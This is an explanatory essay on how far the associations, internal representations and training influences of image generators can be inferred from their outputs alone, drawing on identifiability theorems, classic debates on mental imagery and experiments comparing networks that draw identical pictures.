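# Whether the Inner Relations of Image Generators Can Be Recovered from Their Outputs Alone

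## How image generators work and what an outsider can observe

An image generator is a trained model that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Users usually get no explanation of how the model produced a picture. Suppose someone types "a doctor at a desk" and gets a picture of a man, then tries twenty more times and gets nineteen more men. The model may associate doctors with men, or desks with men. Its training data may have contained mostly male doctors. Or another program may have added a word to the prompt before the model received it. Researchers, auditors and ordinary users often have only the pictures to go on. How much they can work out depends on how the pictures are made and which parts of the process people outside the company can see or control.

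### From noise to picture

Much of the research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture is left. To train one, engineers take a large collection of captioned pictures and spoil each picture with noise, in the proportion

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a runs from nearly 1 (almost all picture) down to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network receives the spoiled picture, a number for the noise level and the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network's weights, the very many numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the guess comes closer to the truth. *CLASP* (2026), a paper on teaching such models new concepts, sets out the common variant known as latent diffusion. There all of this happens on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network, the autoencoder,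 converts between the compressed version and pixels.

To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. It uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts the prediction to get a rough estimate of a clean picture, mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeats. Up to a change of sign and scale, the predicted noise is an estimate of the score function, the direction in which a noisy image must change to become more probable.

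The prompt comes in through a text encoder, a network that turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. At every pass the denoising network combines these numbers with the half-made picture through cross-attention, a mechanism that weighs the words differently for different parts of the picture. This alone tends to give the prompt too weak a hold, so most systems add a device that both *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) and *CritiFusion* (2025) describe, classifier-free guidance. The network makes two predictions per pass, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. In the form that *CritiFusion* uses,

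guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction with an empty prompt.

At w = 0 the prompt has its ordinary effect. Larger values push the picture further toward whatever distinguishes prompted pictures from unprompted ones. If the network's prediction for "a doctor" leans toward men more than its prediction for an empty prompt does, guidance can strengthen the lean, and men can then make up a larger share of the generated doctors than of the doctors in the training data.

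The randomness comes from the starting noise, which a computer generates from a single number called the seed. The sampling rule in *CritiFusion* adds no further noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture. A new seed produces a different desk and a different face, and the person may be a woman instead of a man.

Some generators, called autoregressive, work more like language models. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, or small coded pieces, and predict each token from the prompt and the tokens so far, with a little randomness in each choice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive and part of the same model that writes ChatGPT's text, and contrasts it with the company's earlier DALL·E models, which used diffusion.

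The designs of the leading image generators of 2026 are only partly public. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons of their pictures, had OpenAI's GPT Image models in the top three places, followed by Grok Imagine 2.0, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters, trained by flow matching, a variant in which the network learns a continuous path from noise to pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, gives the size of the image output in tokens and names Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, but doesn't explain how the model produces a picture. OpenAI declined to tell reporters what kind of model powers ChatGPT Images 2.0, according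 to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. The developer Simon Willison paid for 13,342 output tokens when he had that model draw one very large picture, which may mean that it generates pictures token by token, though a company can bill in tokens whatever the design.

### The system around the model

Users of these products rarely interact with the image model alone. Other programs run between the prompt and the finished picture, and an outsider sees only what the whole system produces.

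One of them rewrites prompts. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page for developers, gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open who wears the scarf. The language model that passes the request on specifies that the otter wears it, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. Someone who saw only the pictures, and noticed that the otter always wore the scarf, might credit the image model with a preference that came from the language model. OpenAI returns the revised text to developers. Microsoft's cloud service did the same for DALL·E 3, but Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that customers could not switch the rewriting off and that one prompt might get different rewrites on different runs.

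In the "thinking mode" of ChatGPT Images 2.0, a reasoning model can search the web and rework the request before drawing starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 prompts written to provoke forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, 22.0 percent of the pictures broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 6.7 percent over repeated runs of the same prompts in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

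Filters also limit what an outsider can see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request, on any uploaded pictures, and on the finished image before the user sees it. In the test of the earlier system, the filters would have caught 658 of the 685 rule-breaking pictures from the ordinary mode. An outsider using the same prompts would have seen only the other 27, and could easily have concluded that the model hardly ever makes such pictures.

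So the image model may have received a paragraph about a middle-aged physician in a white coat, with or without the word "man" in it, instead of "a doctor at a desk".

### Three questions about one doctor

The term *inner relations* covers three things that people hope to recover from pictures, and the doctor raises a separate question for each.

An association is a statistical link between concepts in a model's outputs. For example, an outsider can measure how often the model depicts a doctor as male when the prompt doesn't specify gender, and which changes in wording alter that rate. These are facts about a population of images and involve no claim about the network's internals.

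An internal representation is the way the network encodes a feature, such as depth, symmetry or the sex of a figure, in its weights and in its activations, the numbers that pass through it while it makes a picture. When a model draws a doctor as a man, the text encoder's numbers for "doctor" may already resemble its numbers for "man", or they may be neutral and the denoising network may add the sex because the prompt doesn't specify who the doctor is. Either could produce the same row of male doctors, but an engineer who wanted to change the result would have to work on a different part of the model in each case.

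Training influence is how much a generated image would differ if certain training images had been absent. In the doctor example, the influential photographs are those whose removal before training would have resulted in a woman at the desk instead of a man. They need not show doctors, since a large number of pictures of men sitting in offices might have had this effect.

Answering one question does little to answer another. If 90 percent of the people in a generator's pictures are men, either account of the network could still be true, and the generator could have been trained on many different collections of pictures.

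### Levels of access

An outsider learns least from a single found image with no prompt attached. If the image shows a male doctor, it proves that the system can draw one, but not that the system tends to draw doctors as men. The prompt may have asked for a man, the system may draw men and women equally often, or somebody may have picked this picture out of fifty.

With many images, an observer can begin to estimate how often a model produces a given feature. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (Assogba, Pearce and Elliott, 2023) presents a tool for this situation that treats the model as a black box. It sorts between 50,000 and 120,000 images into clusters of similar ones and shows them beside a comparison set, usually of real images. The practitioners interviewed for the paper had normally looked at a few hundred images at most, and they assumed that authors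 chose their best samples for publication. Collecting more images does not correct for that kind of selection. Ten thousand images of doctors from a public gallery, for example, reflect what users asked for and thought worth keeping, as well as what the model tends to produce.

With query access, an outsider can send chosen prompts and collect the results instead of relying on pictures that other people selected. The outsider can also ask counterfactual questions, such as what the system would have produced if the doctor had been a nurse or the desk a workbench. OpenAI ran an evaluation of this kind on its 2025 model, with "a doctor" among the prompts and twenty pictures for each prompt. Across all the prompts for single people, 79 percent of the figures were male, compared with 86 percent for DALL·E 3. For 46 percent of these prompts, the twenty pictures included both men and women, so for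 the other 54 percent, all twenty showed the same gender. If every picture had the same 21 percent chance of showing a woman, only about one prompt in a hundred would produce twenty pictures of the same gender. Gender therefore depended heavily on the prompt, and an average over prompts is a poor guide to what the system does with "doctor".

An observer who can fix the seed can hold the starting noise constant, change one word of the prompt, and attribute the difference between the two pictures to that word, provided no rewriter has changed the rest of the prompt. Some commercial systems permit this. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, the documentation for a Black Forest Labs model, lists a seed for reproducible generation and a switch for automatic prompt expansion. The options OpenAI lists for its own tool, such as size, quality and file format, do not include a seed. Each seed gives only one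 pair of pictures, and the effect of "nurse" may vary with the starting noise, so estimating a rate requires many seeds.

Everything up to this point counts as outputs alone: generated images, with or without control of the prompt.

Access to the training data would let an investigator count the male doctors in it and look for pictures that resemble the generated image. This would not show which pictures influenced the image, since that depends on what the model would have produced without them, but it would narrow the candidates. Outsiders seldom have this access. OpenAI describes its data as a mixture of material from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers. Microsoft mentions pictures of everyday objects, natural scenes, people and abstract concepts, with detailed captions. Neither description is specific enough to estimate how many of the doctors are men.

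Access to the weights differs in kind because it lets an investigator watch the activations and alter them. It does not include the training data, which a company can keep private when it publishes a model. In *DreamReader*, a toolkit for such work, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a small modification on about a thousand prompts with and without spectacles and applied it inside SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model. Putting spectacles on the cartoon lion Simba required intervening in the early blocks of the denoising network, while the late blocks worked best for the film pirate Jack Sparrow. These are a few sample prompts, and the method failed on others, so the results don't establish where the model represents spectacles. But nobody could have guessed the difference from two pictures of the characters in glasses. Methods like this need published weights, and on the Artificial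 Analysis ranking the best model with published weights, Qwen-Image-2.1, stood eighteenth, 160 rating points behind the leader.

### What "recovered" should mean

To explain the doctor picture, a system would have to identify what made the doctor a man and what would have appeared without it. Hardly any system offers such an explanation. A diffusion model's computation consists entirely of noise predictions and never produces a reason. A revised prompt shows what the rewriter added but doesn't explain anything that happened afterwards. A user can ask a chatbot why it drew a man, but the reply is newly generated text and may not match the computation behind the picture. The companies may not have an explanation either. Prakash and colleagues, who have full access to the models they study, write that the mechanisms by which small changes of prompt produce very different images "remain poorly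 understood".

People therefore supply explanations themselves, and it is easy to find one that fits. The twenty pictures, for example, fit at least three: the model associates medicine with men, the model associates desks with men, or the rewriter adds a man. Telling these apart requires trying something new. If medicine is responsible, men should still appear when the doctor stands in a hospital corridor. If the desk is responsible, they should still appear when a novelist sits at it. If the rewriter is responsible, they should become rarer when someone switches it off. An explanation that only fits the pictures already seen is a hypothesis. It counts as "recovered" once it correctly predicts what the model does under changes nobody had tried when it was proposed, and only for the range of changes on which it has succeeded.

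The relevant changes depend on the target. For an association, they are new prompts, which anyone with query access can send. For an internal representation, they include altering the activations, and for training influence, they involve retraining the model without certain images. An outsider can do neither of the last two, so generated images can support a claim about representations or training data only when something else connects them to it, such as a theorem about what outputs determine or an experiment on models that researchers can inspect and retrain.

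## What mathematics says outputs can and cannot determine

Mathematicians and psychologists asked what behaviour reveals about a hidden mechanism decades before image generators existed. Some of their answers are theorems, which hold for every system that satisfies their assumptions. The hard part of applying these theorems to an image generator is usually finding out whether it satisfies those assumptions.

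### Experiments on a sealed machine

Edward Moore, an American mathematician, worked out a very simple case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). An experimenter has a box with buttons and a display. The machine inside has a finite number of states. Its current state determines what the display shows, and the current state and the button pressed together determine the next state. The experimenter may press the buttons in any order but may not open the box.

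Suppose the box has one button and one lamp, and each press toggles the lamp. The machine inside could have two states, or it could cycle through four states with the lamp alternately off and on. The experimenter could not distinguish these machines by pressing the button. Moore proved that when the buttons can lead from any state to any other, all machines that behave alike have the same smallest version, unique apart from the labels on its states. The experimenter may be able to find that version, but cannot determine by pressing buttons whether the real box has extra states.

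Moore also proved that for every finite experiment there is a different machine that would have given the same results, even though some longer experiment would distinguish the two. For example, someone who stops after 999 presses cannot tell a normal lamp from one that works for a thousand presses and then stays dark. A long enough experiment can exclude every alternative if the experimenter knows in advance that the machine has at most n states and no surplus ones. If two states of an n-state machine differ in behaviour at all, some sequence of at most n − 1 presses will reveal the difference.

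The box's starting state can be harder to find. Moore constructed a machine in which any two states behave differently under some test, yet no single run can reveal the starting state, because a button press that distinguishes one pair of states makes another pair impossible to tell apart afterwards. With several identical boxes that all start in the same state, the experimenter can find that state by running a different test on each. Someone who can fix an image generator's seed has a similar advantage.

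A computer running an image generator is also a finite machine. It has too many states for a bound of n − 1 to be useful in practice, but the same reasoning applies. A generator can behave consistently on a thousand prompts and differently on the next, so a measured association may not extend to untested prompts. Surplus states also limit what anyone can learn about internal representations, however many prompts they send.

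### Pictures or statements in the mind

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what the mind stores when people picture something. Some held that it stores something like a picture, a spatial array of light and dark. Others held that it stores propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, in the same format it uses for verbal information. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not show which view was right. No predictions follow from a representation until someone specifies the processes that use it, so every experiment tests a representation and a process together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

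The proof is short. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus, T a process that transforms the encoded version, and D the process that turns the result into a response. Let f be a recoding that converts each representation of the original theory into a different representation in a rival theory, one to one, so that f⁻¹ converts it back. The rival theory then uses these processes:

E* = f ∘ E, T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹, D* = D ∘ f⁻¹,

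where ∘ means that the process on the right runs first. Put the three together and every f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

D* ∘ T* ∘ E* = D ∘ f⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ E = D ∘ T ∘ E.

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Their steps also match, so they can predict the same reaction times if we assume that each step in the rival theory takes as long as the step it copies.

The rival theory doesn't have to translate everything back into the original format before doing any work. Anderson illustrated this with a real experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a pictorial theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In a propositional theory, the mind holds a list of line segments with their lengths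 and angles, plus a statement of how far the letter's axis is tilted, and it turns the letter by changing that one number a little at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is tilted further, but the propositional one never constructs a grid.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not support these conclusions. Hayes-Roth denied, among other things, that an invertible function relates the states of one theory to those of the other, and held that differences in representation can produce qualitatively different performance. For example, a coarse grid blurs all fine detail equally, while a list of statements might lose one line of a letter and keep the rest perfectly. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part. Anderson's paper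 allows for this by dividing the stored picture into meaningful pieces with verbal labels, so that a pictorial theory can predict the same kind of forgetting. This keeps the pictorial theory viable, but it also shows how much freedom theorists have when nobody has specified what a mental picture may be like.

Pylyshyn, who opposed mental pictures, also objected to the claim that the question had no answer. In *Validating Computational Models* (1979), Pylyshyn replied that every science faces possible rival hypotheses, and that a model whose timing follows from its mechanism explains more than one with timings added to fit. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main means of choosing between programs with the same behaviour. This involves comparing how much longer one task takes than another to infer the intermediate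 steps. Anderson had already argued that assuming small, slow changes to an angle is no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow rotations of a picture, and responded further to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

The theorem seems right if a suitable f exists, but the critics seem right that this is a substantial condition. Anderson also accepted that other criteria, such as parsimony or efficiency, might show whether the mind has one code or two. Direct observation of the brain could in principle settle the matter, though nobody could do this in 1978. Somebody who has an image generator's weights can observe its inner workings directly. An outsider is worse off than a psychologist measuring reaction times, because the delay before a picture arrives also includes queues, filters and prompt rewriting.

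Neural networks can differ internally and still produce the same outputs. Two networks can draw the same skull by different internal means, and two linear networks can have different layers that multiply out to the same result. This ambiguity concerns only internal representations. Rival models of the kind Anderson described produce the same outputs, so every association an auditor could measure is also the same.

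### A rotation that no picture reveals

Unlike psychologists, who know what stimulus they presented, someone looking at generated images usually doesn't know the random numbers that went in. This creates a further ambiguity, which even a very small generator can illustrate.

Suppose a generator draws grey squares from two latent variables, u and v. Each is a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The plain generator sets

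brightness = 50 + 10u, size = 50 + 10v.

A second generator turns the pair (u, v) through 45 degrees first. It computes

u′ = (u − v)/√2, v′ = (u + v)/√2

and then uses u′ for brightness and v′ for size. If someone could set u and v by hand, the generators would respond as follows.

| Setting | Plain generator | Rotated generator |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0, v = 0 | brightness 50, size 50 | brightness 50, size 50 |
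| u = 1, v = 0 | brightness 60, size 50 | brightness 57, size 57 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | brightness 50, size 60 | brightness 43, size 57 |

Each control changes one property in the plain generator and both properties in the rotated one. Yet if u and v are independent standard Gaussians, the two generators produce the same images equally often. The probability density of the pair (u, v) is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change that distance. So u′ and v′ are also independent standard Gaussians. A million squares from one generator would be statistically indistinguishable from a million from the other, and brightness would be uncorrelated with size in both sets.

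An observer who could set the controls could identify the generator by changing u alone once and checking whether the size changed. The images show brightness and size, but they don't record the control values that produced them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general. Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes just one of its numbers. For any two or more independent latent variables z₁, …, z_d that have a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f of the latent space onto itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

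The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one. First replace each latent variable by its percentile, which spreads it evenly between 0 and 1. Then convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. Call these two steps together h. Now multiply by a rotation matrix A that has no zero entries, and finally undo h. The result is

f = h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h.

The rotation leaves the joint distribution of the Gaussians unchanged, so undoing h restores the original distribution. Since h treats each variable separately and always increases, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to zⱼ is the entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers, so it isn't zero. There are infinitely many such matrices A, and therefore infinitely many such maps f.

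Inserting f between any generator's latent variables and the rest of the generator creates a new generator that produces the same distribution of images from completely entangled controls. A method that uses only images will give the same answer for both generators, and that answer must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The theorem applies exactly to the starting noise of a standard diffusion model, which consists of independent Gaussian numbers. Query access doesn't help, because the noise doesn't depend on the prompt. If a program rotated the noise before the first pass, the distribution of images would stay the same for every prompt. Fixing the seed and changing a word in the prompt doesn't help either, since both images would come from the same rotated noise, and the distribution of such pairs over many seeds would be unchanged. To detect the rotation, an outsider would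 have to know the noise itself, and knowing the seed is enough only if they also know how the program turns seeds into noise.

Locatello and colleagues allowed that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Such a method relies on an assumption about the data as well as on the data themselves. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture to a few numbers and rebuild it. They tried six methods at six strengths on seven data sets, with fifty random seeds each. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there was apparently no way to identify the good models without labels giving the true factors. An outsider who fits such a model to a collection of generated images may well find separate controls for brightness and size, but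 would have little reason to think that the original generator has the same ones. The theorem concerns the internal representation, so it does not affect the measured association between brightness and size.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Some extra assumptions make the latent variables identifiable. The classical method is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent sources behind a mixture. If the mixture is linear and the sources are independent and not Gaussian, ICA can recover them up to order and scale. In two dimensions, a round cloud of Gaussian points looks the same after it is rotated, whereas two independent uniform variables fill a square whose corners show the rotation. Independence is no longer enough to recover the sources when the mixing is nonlinear, because a curved map can swirl the points inside the square and still leave it evenly filled.

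Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka found a way around the problem in 2016, and Hyvärinen and others extended the method in 2019. In their method, the investigator also observes an auxiliary variable, such as a time or a label, that changes the distributions of the sources while leaving them independent of one another. Suppose that adding "at night" to the prompt raises the variance of the brightness variable from 1 to 4 and doesn't affect size. The rotated generator could then produce the same night pictures only if its two controls had a correlation of −0.6. An investigator who can justifiably assume that the controls are independent under both prompts can therefore rule out the rotated generator. General nonlinear mixtures require more prompts, with sufficiently varied effects.

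The method depends on that assumption of independence, which an outsider cannot verify from pictures. The assumption looks doubtful for many features, since the age and hair colour of a generated doctor presumably vary together even for a fixed prompt. The auxiliary variable must also be known, and it may not be on a service that rewrites prompts. If all these conditions hold, the method can recover a set of latent variables on which the prompt acts, so the result is about internal representations. It cannot recover the starting noise of a diffusion model, because that noise has the same distribution for every prompt.

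*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses text in a similar way, but replaces the assumption that the sources are independent with one about how concepts fit together. It assumes that an abstract concept determines which combinations of parts can occur. "Bicycle", for example, allows wheels, a frame and handlebars only in arrangements that make a bicycle. In this model, concepts form levels, from the text down through shapes and textures to pixels. The paper's guiding principle, causal minimality, is that the true model is the simplest one that could explain the data, which here means the one with the fewest links between levels.

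Their theorem has four conditions:

- The picture contains full information about the concepts at every level.
- The probability densities are smooth.
- Changes in an abstract concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways. If a concept has n parts, the theorem requires n + 1 values of it whose effects are linearly independent.
- Each part has a distinctive pattern of links. For every part there is some group of higher-level concepts that have that part in common and nothing else.

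If cars and bicycles share only wheels, "wheel" meets the last condition. If knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept, and only data that shows them apart can split it.

Suppose one model satisfies all four conditions, and a second model satisfies the first two, produces the same distribution of images, and gives each concept no more parts than the original does. Then every concept in the second model corresponds to exactly one in the original, apart from the order and an invertible change of scale. The proof starts at the top level, where differences in the text show which group of abstract concepts each piece of text influences. The overlaps between these groups isolate single concepts. Once the top level is known, the same step is repeated for the level below, with the top level in place of the text, and so on down.

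This strong conclusion depends on a strong premise. A trained network need not have few links, and a user of an image service cannot count them from outside. Kong and colleagues tested the idea by examining the internal activations of two models with published weights, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, at three stages of the denoising process. For pictures of a cat, a feature from the noisiest stage covered the whole face, while features from the least noisy stage covered the eyes or the mouth. Across 10,000 prompts, switching off the strongest feature at the noisiest stage changed the final picture by 0.220 on a standard measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.002 at the least noisy stage.

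These results fit a hierarchy running from coarse to fine, but they may partly reflect the fact that an early change has more remaining steps in which to spread. The researchers also chose how many features could be active at once. The graph of concepts became tangled when they allowed too many and no longer accounted for the cat when they allowed too few. The version in between can't be checked against the true concepts in Stable Diffusion, because nobody has a list of them. Causal minimality can therefore guide the study of internal representations too, but only for people who already have the activations.

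David Rolnick and Konrad Kording took a more direct approach in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020), using carefully chosen inputs to recover the weights of some networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear in patches, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, if a unit's output is 3 × ReLU(x − 2), an experimenter who tries many values of x will see zero up to x = 2 and a line of slope 3 after that. The position of the crease and the change of slope determine the unit up to a rescaling, since ReLU(3x − 6) gives the same output. In a deeper network, creases from later layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, and the pattern of bends shows how the layers connect. The method recovers weights only up to the order of the units and this kind of rescaling.

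The method needs inputs that can vary by tiny amounts in any direction, and outputs precise enough to show an abrupt change of slope. A public image service accepts discrete words and returns pixels rounded to whole numbers, often compressed, after many passes through the network. It also adds noise that the user doesn't see, and its network probably uses smooth units and attention, which have no abrupt changes of slope. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such a service, though another method might still work. Complete success would recover the weights, and with them the internal representations, but it would not determine training influence, because different collections of images could have led to the same weights.

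### When outputs agree only approximately

These results about latent variables all compare models with exactly equal output distributions, but an auditor with a finite number of pictures can establish only that two distributions are close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly the same outputs can have very different internal representations.

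Their family of models includes autoregressive language models such as GPT-2, ordinary classifiers, and some contrastive models, which learn by matching related inputs. Each of these turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), has another list g(y) for every possible output y, and assigns probabilities by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Diffusion models are not in the family. A generator that predicts image tokens one at a time may belong to it, if it computes its token probabilities in this way.

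If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and output, and their representations vary in enough directions, then those representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Outputs cannot rule out this difference, because multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and compensating in every g(y) leaves the products unchanged. A language model can easily have representations that vary in enough directions, because it has far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

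Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still have different inner relations. Suppose two classifiers share four labels, and in each the lists g(y) are arrows of equal length pointing at right angles to their neighbours. In model A the order round the circle is cat, dog, lorry, car. In model B it is cat, lorry, dog, car. For one photograph of a cat, f(x) has length 1 and points 10 degrees away from "cat", toward "dog" in model A and toward "lorry" in model B. If the arrows have length 5, the runner-up receives a probability of about 1.7 percent, and a patient observer can see that the models disagree about which label comes second. If the arrows have length 20, the runner-up receives less than one part in ten million, so both models answer "cat" practically every time. Cats are still next to dogs in model A and opposite them in model B, and no linear map converts one arrangement into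 the other.

The proof in Nielsen and colleagues works the same way. As the arrows lengthen, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, shrinks toward zero, while the representations stay just as different. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have dissimilar representations. The researchers saw something similar in practice when classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, performed about equally well but sometimes had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks became more alike, so the dissimilarity that the theorem allows is not inevitable.

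They also constructed a different distance between distributions that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so a disagreement about a very unlikely output still counts. It is of little use to someone who has only images, because an event with a probability of one in ten million will probably not turn up in a million samples, and image services don't normally return the probabilities of the tokens they didn't choose. The theorem limits what near-equal outputs imply about representations in the layer just before the output. Near-equal outputs do imply roughly similar associations, at least for the more common ones, since models with almost the same output distribution draw men and women at almost the same rates.

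*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question about earlier layers and separates two properties that people often confuse. A representation has statistical identifiability if training the same kind of model again gives the same representation, apart from some simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if it also matches the true factors behind the data. A method that gives the same wrong representation every time would meet only the statistical requirement.

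Their main theorem, published in March 2026, divides a network into an encoder, which produces the inner representation, and a decoder, which turns this into the output. Suppose that training fixes the output of the whole network. Then the inner representations from two training runs agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most

ε = c × √(2L + L²) × Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model and L measures how far the decoder distorts small distances. If L is zero, equal steps in the representation always produce equal steps in the output, and only the rigid motion remains uncertain. The bound loosens quickly, however. The square root is about 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so a decoder that distorts distances by 10 percent already allows a considerable error.

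In tests with small autoencoders on handwritten digits, less distortion went with closer agreement between runs. The researchers also compared pairs of larger models trained separately on the same data. After the best rigid motion, the average error was 15 percent of the width of the representation space for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 21 percent for ResNet-18, an image classifier. This agreement is real but loose for reading off individual features. ICA could remove part of the remaining uncertainty about rotation without comparing the models directly, achieving 25 to 60 percent of what the best rigid fit achieved.

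Recovering the true factors also requires that the factors be independent and not Gaussian, that the model reconstruct its data perfectly, and that the process that turned the factors into images roughly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black background meets the distance requirement, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-drawn scenes, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA scored 0.79 for keeping factors separate, and the best of three specialised models scored 0.61. On photographs of a real robot, a specialised model scored 0.51 and the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44. These are best-case scores, because the experimenters used the true factors to select the training settings. An outsider without labels would face the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found.

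Work by Nelson and colleagues suggests that it may be possible to study an image generator's internal representations without the original weights. Someone with the model's design and training data could train a second copy and study that, provided the model's outputs are identifiable and its decoder distorts distances very little. The images alone would not be enough to make the copy, because the theorem compares separate runs of the same training procedure on the same data.

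## Experiments in which different networks produce the same images

Ordinary training might produce the same internal workings every time, even if two networks with the same outputs can differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull and found that they work very differently (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025, revised October 2026).

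### Two networks that draw one skull

These networks are far simpler than a commercial image generator. Each takes one pixel's x and y coordinates, which range from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The networks take no prompt or noise. A program draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel.

Such a network can produce symmetry with a single neuron. One of the functions its neurons may use is 2e^(−x²) − 1, which equals about 0.56 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. If a neuron applies this function to x, and everything later in the network depends on x only through that neuron, the left half of the picture will mirror the right.

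The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw fifteen pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program copied the networks that generated them, randomly changed the copies' weights, and occasionally added a neuron or a connection. Users could publish a result for others to breed further, and they often had no particular picture in mind. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

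The second skull came from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the Picbreeder network as an ordinary stack of layers, because all three attempts to reproduce the skull by gradient descent on the original irregular wiring had failed. Where a connection skipped layers, they inserted neurons that pass a value along unchanged, so the rewritten network performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. The two skulls look identical. Gradient descent could in principle have arrived at the Picbreeder weights, since the layered network can represent them.

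Every neuron in these networks has a value at every pixel position, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 patterns are different, and the other neurons repeat them for later layers. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only in the output layer, after twelve layers without symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation.

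They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. One weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made one eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, such changes smeared or broke up the picture, usually destroying its symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem.

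The researchers needed the weights to find these differences in internal representations, because the pictures could not have revealed them. The skull picture shows the network's entire behaviour, since each pixel is the output for one possible input. Someone who has seen the whole picture would therefore learn nothing more by querying the network. An auditor of a commercial generator can always send another prompt, because each picture is only one of countless possible outputs.

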